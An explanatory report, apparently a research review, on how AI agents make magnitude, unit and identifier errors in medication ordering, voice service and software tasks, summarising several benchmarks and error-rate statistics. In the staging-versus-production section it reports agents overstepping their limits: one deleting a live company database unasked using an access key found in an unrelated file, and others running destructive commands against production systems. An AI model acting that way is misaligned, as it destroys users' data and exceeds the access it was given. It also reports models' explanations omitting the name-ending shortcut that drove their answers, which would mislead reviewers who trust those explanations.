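|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Rough size of each length on a common scale | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

In close comparisons, the true difference between the lengths was almost unrelated to the model's preference. The two cues still predicted that preference well, so the model was making systematic errors rather than guessing.

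An explanation can predict a model's answers without describing what goes on inside the model, so Sasaki and colleagues also intervened in the models' internal activations. They looked for parts of the activations that carried the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced these with the values from other questions. The answers changed as the cue explanation predicted more often after these swaps than after swaps of parts that represented each quantity on a common scale. The common-scale swaps still did better than chance, so the models also had some common-scale information.

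Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open-weight models: the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the base versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, and two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. They tested no frontier models. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps, so the results do not show how well a model compares quantities when it reasons step by step or uses a calculator. A model that first writes "1.2 m = 120 cm" has an easier comparison to make, and a model that calls a calculator does not need to judge the sizes itself.

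An agent that does answer at once would be weakest on doses near a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 mg and the order is for 900 mcg. The margin is about −0.05 and the cues conflict, so a small model might well judge the dose to be over the limit. The unit errors described above have much larger margins, 0.34 for a factor of 2.2 and 1.59 for the Septra overdose. Even these models would probably have recognized that 38½ tablets are more than one, if something had prompted them to compare the two.

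### Units in longer tasks

Agents often continue from a result that an earlier step or another program produced. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested what happens when such a result is in an unexpected unit. They gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a grade-school math problem and asked them to finish it. In some versions, they changed the unit partway through.

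One problem asks how many hours Larry jogs in total if he jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days. The original solution got as far as 240 minutes, while the altered one gave 14,400 seconds. The conversion was correct, so the model only had to account for the change of unit and divide by 3,600 instead of 60.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted a wrong sum, such as 42 + 14 = 54. Each test used 100 problems. These are the results for seven of the models, with accuracy in percent and drops in percentage points:

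| Model | Original unit | Changed unit | Drop after changed unit | Drop after wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83 | 50 | 33 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 77 | 20 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85 | 74 | 11 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 91 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100 | 93 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 98 | 2 | none |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 96 | 1 | 8 |

The weaker models often carried on without mentioning the change of unit. When one question asked for minutes, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 10,800 seconds where the original solution had 180 minutes, pointed out the inconsistency and went back to minutes.

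Larger models did better on both tests, but size helped much less with units than with wrong sums. However, only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini after the unit was changed were statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only at the 90% level. GPT-5.2's eight-point drop could be due to chance. None of these is a current frontier model.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also urge caution because many of the questions do not say which unit to use. If a question asks only how long something takes, 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes, but the scoring would count it as wrong. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be correct quantities in an unexpected unit. This would be harmless in a conversation, where the reader sees the word "seconds", but could be serious in a tool call, where a field that expects minutes may receive only the number.

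*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) also reports unit errors that nobody had planted. An agent had to design routes for a fleet of asteroid-mining spacecraft, a task taken from an international competition. The agent wrote a program to calculate the routes, ran it, read the error messages and tried again. The competition's official checking software tested the results.

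Del Campo and colleagues manually reviewed more than 600 of these attempts, all made by an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged inconsistent units and coordinate systems to be the most critical and pervasive source of error. The agent mixed kilometers with meters and days with seconds. It often took values from a software library in the library's own units and combined them with values in the competition's units without converting either. The Mars Climate Orbiter error was of the same kind, except that the unit was given in a specification rather than in a library's documentation.

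The ranking is the researchers' own judgment, and it applies to one model that is no longer current. They also compared newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only on the quality of their written plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 21 points out of 26. The researchers found that the models' plans were generally much better than their programs, so a sound plan doesn't guarantee consistent units.

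The agent was also poor at tracing an error back to the units. In one typical case, it passed a distance in astronomical units (about 150 million kilometers each) to a program that expected kilometers, so the program could not find a route. Instead of printing out the values, the agent usually assumed that the ship was leaving at the wrong time and kept widening the range of launch dates it searched. Like Levitt, who thought of a research program, it looked for another explanation without questioning the number.

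After early trials, del Campo and colleagues added a warning about keeping units consistent across libraries to the agent's instructions. Even so, none of its attempts produced a route that passed the official check, though faulty units were only one of several reasons.

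## Identifier errors: confusable names and invented codes

Unlike a dose, which can be slightly too high, a record number is either right or wrong. A lookup catches a wrong number if it belongs to nobody, but not if it belongs to another patient, like 4471920 in the Maria Keller example.

The chance that an invented code matches a real one depends on what share of the possible codes are in use. If a hospital has issued three million of the ten million possible seven-digit patient numbers, a number that an agent invents at random has a 30% chance of belonging to a patient. Many computer systems instead use UUIDs, which are random 32-character codes. They have so many possible values that an invented one almost certainly matches no record. But UUIDs don't protect against an agent picking the wrong code from a list of real ones.

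An invented name can also be dangerous when software accepts inexact matches. If an agent tries to order a drug that does not exist and the ordering system returns the nearest match in its catalogue instead of an error, the agent may order a real drug that nobody asked for.

### Names that people confuse

Look-alike, sound-alike names are spelled or pronounced so similarly that people can mistake one for another. A well-known pair is hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

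The simplest measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine differ only in the middle, where it takes three substitutions to turn "oxy" into "ala". Their edit distance is therefore 3, or 0.27 when divided by the 11 letters in each name.

For names that do not line up so neatly, a program builds up the distance from shorter pieces. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other, then

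d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two latest letters match and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a letter, insert one, or keep or replace one.

Another measure counts the pairs of neighbouring letters that two names share. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine have ten pairs each and share six (hy, yd, dr, zi, in and ne), which gives a similarity of 2 × 6 / 20 = 0.6. Edit distance can also compare sounds. The x in hydroxyzine stands for two sounds, k and s, so the spoken names are 4 edits apart.

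People also confuse hydroxyzine with Hydrocet, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide, according to Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* (2025). Edit distance would not have predicted all of these. The table adds morphine, which is not on their list, for comparison:

| Compared with hydroxyzine | Edit distance | Divided by length of longer name |
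|---|---|---|
| hydralazine | 3 | 0.27 |
| Thorazine | 6 | 0.55 |
| Hydrocet | 6 | 0.55 |
| morphine | 7 | 0.64 |
| hydrochlorothiazide | 11 | 0.58 |

Morphine is fewer edits away from hydroxyzine than hydrochlorothiazide is. Dividing by length narrowly reverses the order. Edit distance gives no special weight to the start of a name, but a reader who takes in "hydro" and guesses the rest could easily misread hydroxyzine as hydrochlorothiazide.

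Lambert and colleagues therefore measured confusion in people by testing 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians on 77 drug names, under conditions that made the names hard to see, hear or remember. Participants typed the name they thought they had perceived, then picked it from a menu. The researchers compared each name's error rate in these tests with its rate of real mix-ups at a national pharmacy chain in the United States.

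The correlation was 0.50 with the real error rates on a logarithmic scale, so the tests accounted for about a quarter of the variation between names. That makes them useful for screening a proposed name, but other factors must account for most of the variation. The real error rates also come from reports, which omit mix-ups that nobody noticed.

These tests work because they strain people's eyes, ears and memory. An agent that receives typed text has no trouble seeing a name, so the names that pharmacists confuse may not be the ones a model confuses. For the same reason, tall-man lettering, which capitalizes the part of a name that differs, may not help a model.

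### How an order reaches the wrong patient

Doctors rarely type a patient's number, so most wrong-patient orders begin when the doctor selects the wrong patient. The doctor may click the row above the right one or confuse two patients with similar names. Newborn twins are especially easy to confuse because they share a surname and a date of birth and may not have first names yet.

Interruptions cause the same error. A doctor is about to order a drug for one patient when a nurse calls about another. The doctor opens the second patient's chart to answer the question, then enters the first patient's order there. As with Lucca's 160, the order is what the doctor intended, but the wrong selection is active on the screen.

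An agent can choose the wrong search result, much as a person can click the wrong row. If it works on several patients in one session, all their record numbers are in its context, and it has to attach the right one to every order. Some tools may keep a "current patient" setting instead of requiring a record number in each call, and an agent using one could make the same error as the interrupted doctor.

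### Drug names that share an ending

A language model learns about a drug from the text around its name. Hydroxyzine appears near words about itching and allergies, and hydralazine near words about blood pressure, which may help a model tell them apart despite their similar spelling. But drugs of the same class appear in similar text, and they often have similar names because the World Health Organization assigns standard word parts to drug classes. The names of penicillin antibiotics, for example, end in "-cillin".

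In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on these word parts, or affixes, most of which are endings. They took 653 affixes, each with a real drug as an example, from a list kept by the American Medical Association, and made up two more names for each. For ampicillin, these were dimicillin, which joins a meaningless stem to the real ending, and dimiglimto, which is entirely meaningless. They searched Google to make sure that the invented drugs did not exist.

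The models answered multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The multiple-choice question "What is dimicillin?" offered the definition that fits the ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug" as options. The open-ended question asked whether dimicillin was effective for a condition that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each open-ended answer treated the invented drug as real, and its judgments matched human labels in 92% of 300 cases.

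Mo and colleagues tested ten models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, Qwen2.5-7B and three small medical models. The models were more likely to accept an invented drug name as real if it had a real ending than if it was entirely meaningless. In the multiple-choice task, the larger models, including Llama and both Geminis, picked the definition that fitted the ending more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did. On the open questions, two of the medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, did worst and often accepted even the meaningless names.

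The models could accept even an invented name like "tablecillin" as a real drug. Prompting them to weigh the evidence first made them reject more invented drugs, but also slightly more real ones.

Few answers that accepted an invented drug expressed any doubt. The share was 1.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 27% for Olmo and 34% for Meditron.

#### Measuring where the knowledge comes from

A model that knows ampicillin is an antibiotic may have learned this about ampicillin or inferred it from the ending. To separate the two, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense and recorded the probability p that the model gave to the right answer. With R for a real part and N for a nonsense part, and the stem written first, the scores are:

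affix score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

stem score = (p_RN − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

holistic score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

The holistic score measures how much the model relies on the whole name rather than on either part alone. The three scores add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the ending intact, 0.2 with only the stem intact and 0.1 with neither. The affix score is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, and the other two are 0.125 each, so the model relies mostly on the ending.

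Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of nonsense parts. They assigned a drug to whichever score led by at least 0.1, unless the model failed to distinguish the real name reliably from nonsense. Here are the numbers of drugs in each group:

| Model and task | Ending | Whole name | Stem | Mixed | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
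| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Meditron3-7B, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Olmo 3 7B, open question | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open question | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3-7B, open question | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

The models relied on the name's ending for 18% to 32% of drugs when picking a definition, and for 6% to 17% when judging a treatment. Knowing roughly what class a drug belongs to is often enough to pick a definition but not to judge a treatment. Meditron's count of 474 drugs in the last column mostly reflects that it accepted nearly every name, real or not.

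In the multiple-choice task, Olmo relied somewhat more on the ending for drugs that were rare in its training data, which suggests that an agent would be most at risk with such drugs. Mo and colleagues also compared how each model splits names into tokens with the true boundary between stem and ending, and found no significant link to the affix score in any model or task.

The models rarely mentioned the shortcut when explaining their answers. For each of the three models, the researchers took 70 real drugs that the model identified mainly by the ending and asked it to explain its choice. The models picked the right definition 172 times and mentioned the ending in 7 of those answers. With invented stems, where the ending was the only clue, they picked the matching definition 109 times and mentioned the ending 22 times. A program that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of guesswork would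 therefore miss most of these cases.

The shortcut was easier to find inside the model. Mo and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations of an early layer of Olmo controlled it. Pushing the activations one way along this direction made the model answer "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names it had firmly accepted. Pushing them the other way made it accept 76% of those it had firmly rejected.

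#### Mixing up real drugs

An ordering system that checks names against its catalogue will reject an invented drug name such as dimicillin. The greater danger is that a model applies information about one real drug to another whose name has the same ending, because both names pass the check.

Mo and colleagues show that a model can confuse drugs with similar names, but they don't report how often this happens. They give two examples from Olmo 3 7B. Asked about antazoline, an antihistamine, the model described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. It then said that antazoline was not a standard treatment for allergic conjunctivitis. Asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, it gave targets and trial results that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib".

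Both drugs had high affix scores. Antazoline's was 2.27. A score above 1 means that invented names with the same ending raised the probability more than the real name did. The model described minocycline and zolpidem, which had high holistic scores, without borrowing from related drugs. These four hand-picked answers from one small model fit the theory, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

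In the paper, 55 of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real contained claims that annotators could trace to real drugs. Often the model had mistaken the invented name for another name for a real drug and given that drug's properties. An agent that made this mistake could order the real drug.

Mo and colleagues tested models on questions rather than orders. They scored only three 7-billion-parameter models because the method requires access to a model's probabilities, and they tested no frontier models in either part.

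### Codes over the phone

Many voice agents use one program to turn speech into text, a language model to decide what to do, and another program to read the reply aloud. If the first program transcribes a B in a confirmation code as a D, the language model receives the wrong code with no sign of the error.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice agents on 213 tasks in airline service, hospital staff administration and IT support, with a second AI system playing the caller. An agent completed a task only if it left the database in exactly the right state, so it failed if it used a nonexistent code or changed someone else's record.

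Seven of the agents were chains of this kind. Among their speech recognition programs, Scribe v2.2 got names, dates and codes right close to 100% of the time, while the others ranged from 59% to 78%. Such errors can easily be missed in the usual measure of speech recognition, the share of words wrong, because one wrong character in a code barely changes it.

Agents that recognized these details more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Those with less than 70% accuracy completed 37% of tasks on average, and the others completed 60%. However, the comparison covers only seven systems, and they also used different language models, which affect task completion too. Two agents used the same speech recognition program, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

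The chains' average completion rate fell by 10 percentage points when the caller had a French accent, 10 with café noise and 19 with both. Three other agents used a single model that takes in and produces speech directly, and their average changed by no more than 5 points in any of these conditions. The test used only one accented voice and one background noise, so other voices or noises could give different results.

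Agents also make mistakes when they read codes aloud. Bogavelli and colleagues found that wrong, missing and similar-sounding characters were the main faults in the agents' speech. A caller who hears a wrong confirmation code has no way to tell that it is wrong, and may use it later.

### Live systems mistaken for test systems

Software developers usually keep a test copy of a system, often called staging, separate from production, the live version that customers use. Confusing the two is an identifier error, even though every code involved is real. Developers have published accounts of several such cases from 2026, which show how the errors arise but not how often.

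In April, the coding assistant Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent one request, and the database was gone nine seconds later.

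The request identified the volume only by a code starting with 3d2c42fb, which did not indicate that the volume held live data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab points out that a person knows staging and production are different even when the interface presents them the same way, but an agent often does not.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation fits the facts but is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards and a model's explanation can leave out what drove its choice, as the drug-name experiment showed. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so deleting the staging volume would also have been wrong.

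Crane and Railway disagree about the access key, which Crane had created to manage web addresses. Crane complains that every Railway key gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a key. Railway later recovered the data, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* also reports. Railway now delays deletions requested through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

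*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how Claude Code destroyed the live system behind an online course platform in February with a command that specified no target. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new computer without this file, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started building duplicates.

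Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev let it continue. The command would have been a sensible way to remove the duplicates before the replacement, but the state file now listed the production system.

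The agent deleted two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon restored the database a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the agent acted on the live system because it had swapped the state file.

An agent can also put the right address in the wrong field. In July, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair a personal project's database with a tool called Prisma. To plan a change, Prisma used a scratch copy called a shadow database. Will Madden of Prisma explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool wiped this copy at the start of every run without asking. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's,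 and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Within minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Backups and other sources preserved most of the content.

People make this error too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's help forum, the user azarapersi describes running the same command with the live database's address in the same field and losing every table. Prisma's documentation had warned against using one address for both databases. Madden, who is promoting the new version of Prisma, writes that it has no shadow database, and so no field where this mistake could be made.

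## How often agents make these errors

Published test results seldom show how often agents get a dose, a unit or a patient number wrong. Most are given as a success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly, in which every failure counts the same. Suppose one agent fails ten of 100 ordering tasks because it runs out of time, and another fails five because it orders for the wrong patient. The second agent has the higher success rate, 95% compared with 90%, but a hospital would be much safer with the first.

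### Three medication orders in 300 tasks

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a simulated hospital record built from the data of 100 real Stanford patients, with names and numbers replaced. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for it, such as finding a patient's record number, averaging a day's blood glucose readings, recording a blood pressure or ordering a test. The agent reads and writes the record through FHIR, the standard interface for health records, and has at most eight rounds per task. A program compares its answers with reference answers and checks the contents of its orders against rules. An invalid request or a task that runs past eight rounds counts as a failure, just like an order for the wrong patient.

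Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 69.7% of the tasks. It did much better on questions (85.3%) than on tasks that required an action (54.0%). Scores have since risen a lot. *Cura 1T* (2026), which presents a medical model of the same name, reports 93.7% for the best frontier model in its comparison, 94.0% for the released version of its own model and 97.3% for a version trained specifically for these tasks.

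Before that training, the model often chose the right action but wrote a faulty request. Some requests lacked a required field, some had a wrong code, and others did not match what the user had asked for. A real hospital system would probably reject an order with a missing field, but it might well accept a code that belongs to a different drug. The score rose from 84.7% to 97.3% after the training, but the developers had also corrected a fault in the test's configuration, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

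Even a perfect score would be only weak evidence that an agent gets doses right. Two kinds of task concern replacing magnesium or potassium, but Ghafouri (2026) points out in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* that only three of the 300 tasks call for a medication order. In the others, the right response is to order no drug. An agent that multiplied every drug dose by ten could therefore still score 99%. The potassium task also supplies the drug's code and the dosing rule, so the agent doesn't have to choose between drugs with similar names.

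Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks to MedAgentBench and ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, twice on each of the 315 tasks. The benchmark's original grader accepted 48% and 45% of their runs, respectively. The rest of the study required runs that were correct in every step, and the agents produced so few of these with medication orders that Ghafouri had to script 32 of the 34. The two models evidently struggled with these orders, but we can't tell how many of their doses were wrong, because a run could also be unsuitable for skipping a lab check. The original grader doesn't catch skipped checks, and it passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had removed a required one.

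A skipped or misread lab result can itself produce a magnitude error. *ART* (2026) reviewed failures on MedAgentBench and found agents that reported no recent potassium level when there was one, or picked the wrong value, often because they had not sorted the results by date. MedAgentBench's example of a potassium task sets the dose by this rule:

dose = 10 mEq × (3.5 − level) / 0.1

A patient whose current level is 3.4 needs 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts). If the agent uses an old reading of 2.5 instead, the same dosing rule gives 100 mEq. The patient would get ten times the right dose, but *ART* would list the error under data retrieval.

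### Longer tasks and saved orders

MedAgentBench's server confirms an order without saving it. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) saves agents' orders to the patient's record, so a program can look up the drug, dose and frequency afterwards. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent has to read the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write up the plan, which takes 27 tool calls on average.

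They tested 12 models, three times on each task. These are the percentages for the four best and for the best open-weight model:

| Model | All tasks | 26 prescribing tasks | Right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 18.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

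OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which are not in this comparison.

GPT-5.5 failed 59% of the prescribing tasks. Tasks have between six and seven checkpoints on average, and an agent has to pass all of them, so failing a task doesn't necessarily mean prescribing the wrong dose. Of the checkpoints GPT-5.5 failed, 42.5% concerned clinical reasoning, 28.1% the written notes, 19.4% actions such as orders, and 10.0% finding data.

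Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that most of the failed actions were orders that the agent had described in its notes but never placed. A missing order can harm a patient, but checking the contents of orders would not reveal it. Many of the reasoning failures were near misses, in which the agent left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The published breakdown does not separate missing doses from missing warnings.

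In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produced too little cortisol. It got the type of illness wrong and recommended the drug fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not order one. Both failures could have harmed her, although neither involved a wrong magnitude, unit or identifier.

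PhysicianBench may also be poorly suited to finding unit errors. The paper lists the main fields of the medication-order tool as patient, drug name, dose value and frequency. If the tool has no separate field for the unit, the test cannot show whether an agent would fill one in correctly.

### Categories that mix different errors

Some researchers have labelled unit errors and mix-ups between similar items, but merged them with other errors before publishing the counts. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave agents 224 tasks in copies of the office apps Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program compared the database before and after each run and failed the agent for any change the task did not call for. An agent would therefore fail if it sent a message to the right person and a copy to someone else.

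The nine models were mostly small or inexpensive: DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. Without documentation for the programs, they completed between 29% (Llama) and 76% (DeepSeek) of the tasks. Documentation raised the average by 7 percentage points.

Gemini 3 Flash then read 4,032 of the runs and marked which of 31 types of error each one contained. One type includes unit confusion, counting errors and faulty sorting, and another includes both confusing similar entities and misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to. The published figures combine these two with 14 other types as "reasoning failures", which occurred in 53.6% of the runs that Pysklo and colleagues analysed. "Parameter errors", which occurred in 43.3% of runs, range from invented identifiers to text in a field that needs a number.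 DeepSeek had the lowest rate of parameter errors (24.1%) and Llama the highest (80.9%).

These percentages include errors that the agents later corrected, so they overstate the damage. They also depend on the judgement of a single model, which was one of the nine tested.

Two of the examples show how much errors within one category can differ. Gemini 3 Flash opened a direct message in Slack and received the channel's identifier, DUPUX56JRI2. Two steps later it used D01L06A7W3N, which it had made up. Slack rejected it because no such channel existed, so nobody got the wrong message. GPT-OSS-120B had to create a high-priority issue in Linear and entered "HIGH", which the program rejected because the field takes a whole number. The model looked for the right code, found nothing and guessed 3, but the code for high priority is 2. The format check led the agent to replace an entry that any person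 would have understood with a valid but wrong one.

*CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of long healthcare workflows with many written policies, has the same limitation on a larger scale. It sorts 5,886 failed runs into categories such as clinical reasoning (35.4%), tool use (10.7%) and hallucination (0.8%). An order for the wrong patient could fall under any of these three, depending on its cause.

Testers could get the missing counts with little effort when they already know the right order. A program could check the patient, drug, number and unit separately against that order, and flag any number that is wrong by a power of ten. A hospital could then see how many wrong orders would have got through, though not what caused them.

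### Medication reviews and dose calculations

A study of real patients in England suggests that wrong numbers and names are a small share of the mistakes models make about medication. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the records of 277 adults. The model had to find problems with each patient's medication and recommend what to do, and an experienced clinician judged its answers.

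The model flagged a problem in all 206 patients who had one, but got everything right in only 130 of the 277 (46.9%). The researchers counted 178 failures and attributed 153 of them (86%) to poor judgement of the context:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence on uncertain information | 51 |
| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 |
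| Recommending an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 |
| Factual errors | 25 |

Some of the factual errors resemble identifier errors. The model mistook Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for a product containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, a calcium channel blocker in another, and an opioid in a third. For 11 patients, it applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines.

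A model can also get a dose wrong by misreading the context. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. The model mistook the second prescription for a duplicate, even though its instructions included a warning that doctors often combine prescriptions this way. It recommended stopping the second prescription, which would have cut her dose by a third.

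The clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

These shares depend heavily on the study's design. The model wrote advice about one patient at a time, so it could not send an order to the wrong patient or enter a dose in the wrong unit. It had no doctors' notes and could not ask for more information, which probably added to the failures of context. The only clinician saw the model's answers before judging the case and may have been swayed by them. The researchers also chose many of the patients because their prescriptions looked risky, so the failure rate does not apply to patients in general. They tested three other open-weight models, which did worse, but no frontier models.

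*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025) compares 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards with three models on pure calculation, using nine questions about children's doses answered in the summer of 2024. The nurses got 93.1% right on average, or about one wrong answer in 15. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 got everything right, and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, got 66% right.

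The models took between 16 and 75 seconds. The nurses averaged 27 minutes, but the standard deviation was 140 minutes, so a few probably left the survey open while doing something else.

All three models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do at least as well. But the models were given written questions with the numbers already picked out, while an agent has to find the weight in the record and enter the result in the right field. Most of the errors in the previous sections happened at those steps. Nine questions are also far too few to show that a model is reliable.

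### What a perfect record can prove

Suppose an agent places n orders and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate would make a perfect record very unlikely, so the record rules out high rates, but it can't rule out low ones. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a perfect record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

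The approximation 3/n works well when n is larger than about 30. For 300 orders, it gives 1%. A hospital system that places 10,000 orders a day could then have up to 100 errors a day, even though the agent made none in the test. The true number may be much lower, but a test of 300 orders is too small to show that.

The table applies the exact formula to the tests in this section, assuming an agent made no errors. It includes a second version of MedAgentBench, which adds 300 multi-step tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests.

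| Trials without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Errors in 10,000 orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (medication orders in MedAgentBench) | 63% | 6,300 |
| 9 (questions in the nurse survey) | 28% | 2,800 |
| 26 (prescribing tasks in PhysicianBench) | 11% | 1,100 |
| 300 (all tasks in MedAgentBench) | 1% | 100 |
| 600 (both versions of MedAgentBench) | 0.5% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

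To show that an agent errs in fewer than one order in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 orders without an error, or about 47,000 with one error.

A test of 300 tasks can miss error rates far above one in 10,000. The Toronto children's hospital's figure was one tenfold error per 1,600 patient-days. If an agent made one per 1,600 orders, it would have an 83% chance of completing 300 orders without any.

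The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running 100 tasks three times each gives less information than running 300 different tasks once, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If each of GPT-5.5's runs on PhysicianBench had succeeded independently with a probability of 46.3%, it would have got about 10% of the tasks right three times in a row. It got 28% right three times in a row, because it tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

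Physicians can't write 30,000 tasks by hand, but software can vary the patients, weights and units in a smaller set, as Atta-Duncan's program did with word problems. That smaller set still has to include the situations in which the agent fails. For example, testing Mistral on any number of extra volume additions would not have revealed its trouble with repeated lengths.

A hospital could also have the agent draft orders while doctors still place the real ones, and then compare the two. At 10,000 orders a day, this would produce 30,000 comparisons in three days. Someone would have to review every difference, since doctors make these errors too. The comparison would miss any error that the doctor and the agent both made.

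## What must hold for a safeguard built for people to work for an agent

Hospitals seldom know exactly how often their staff make these errors, but some of their most respected safeguards work without that knowledge. These safeguards change the ward, the tube or the screen to make a particular wrong action impossible, whoever attempts it.

### Designs that block the wrong action

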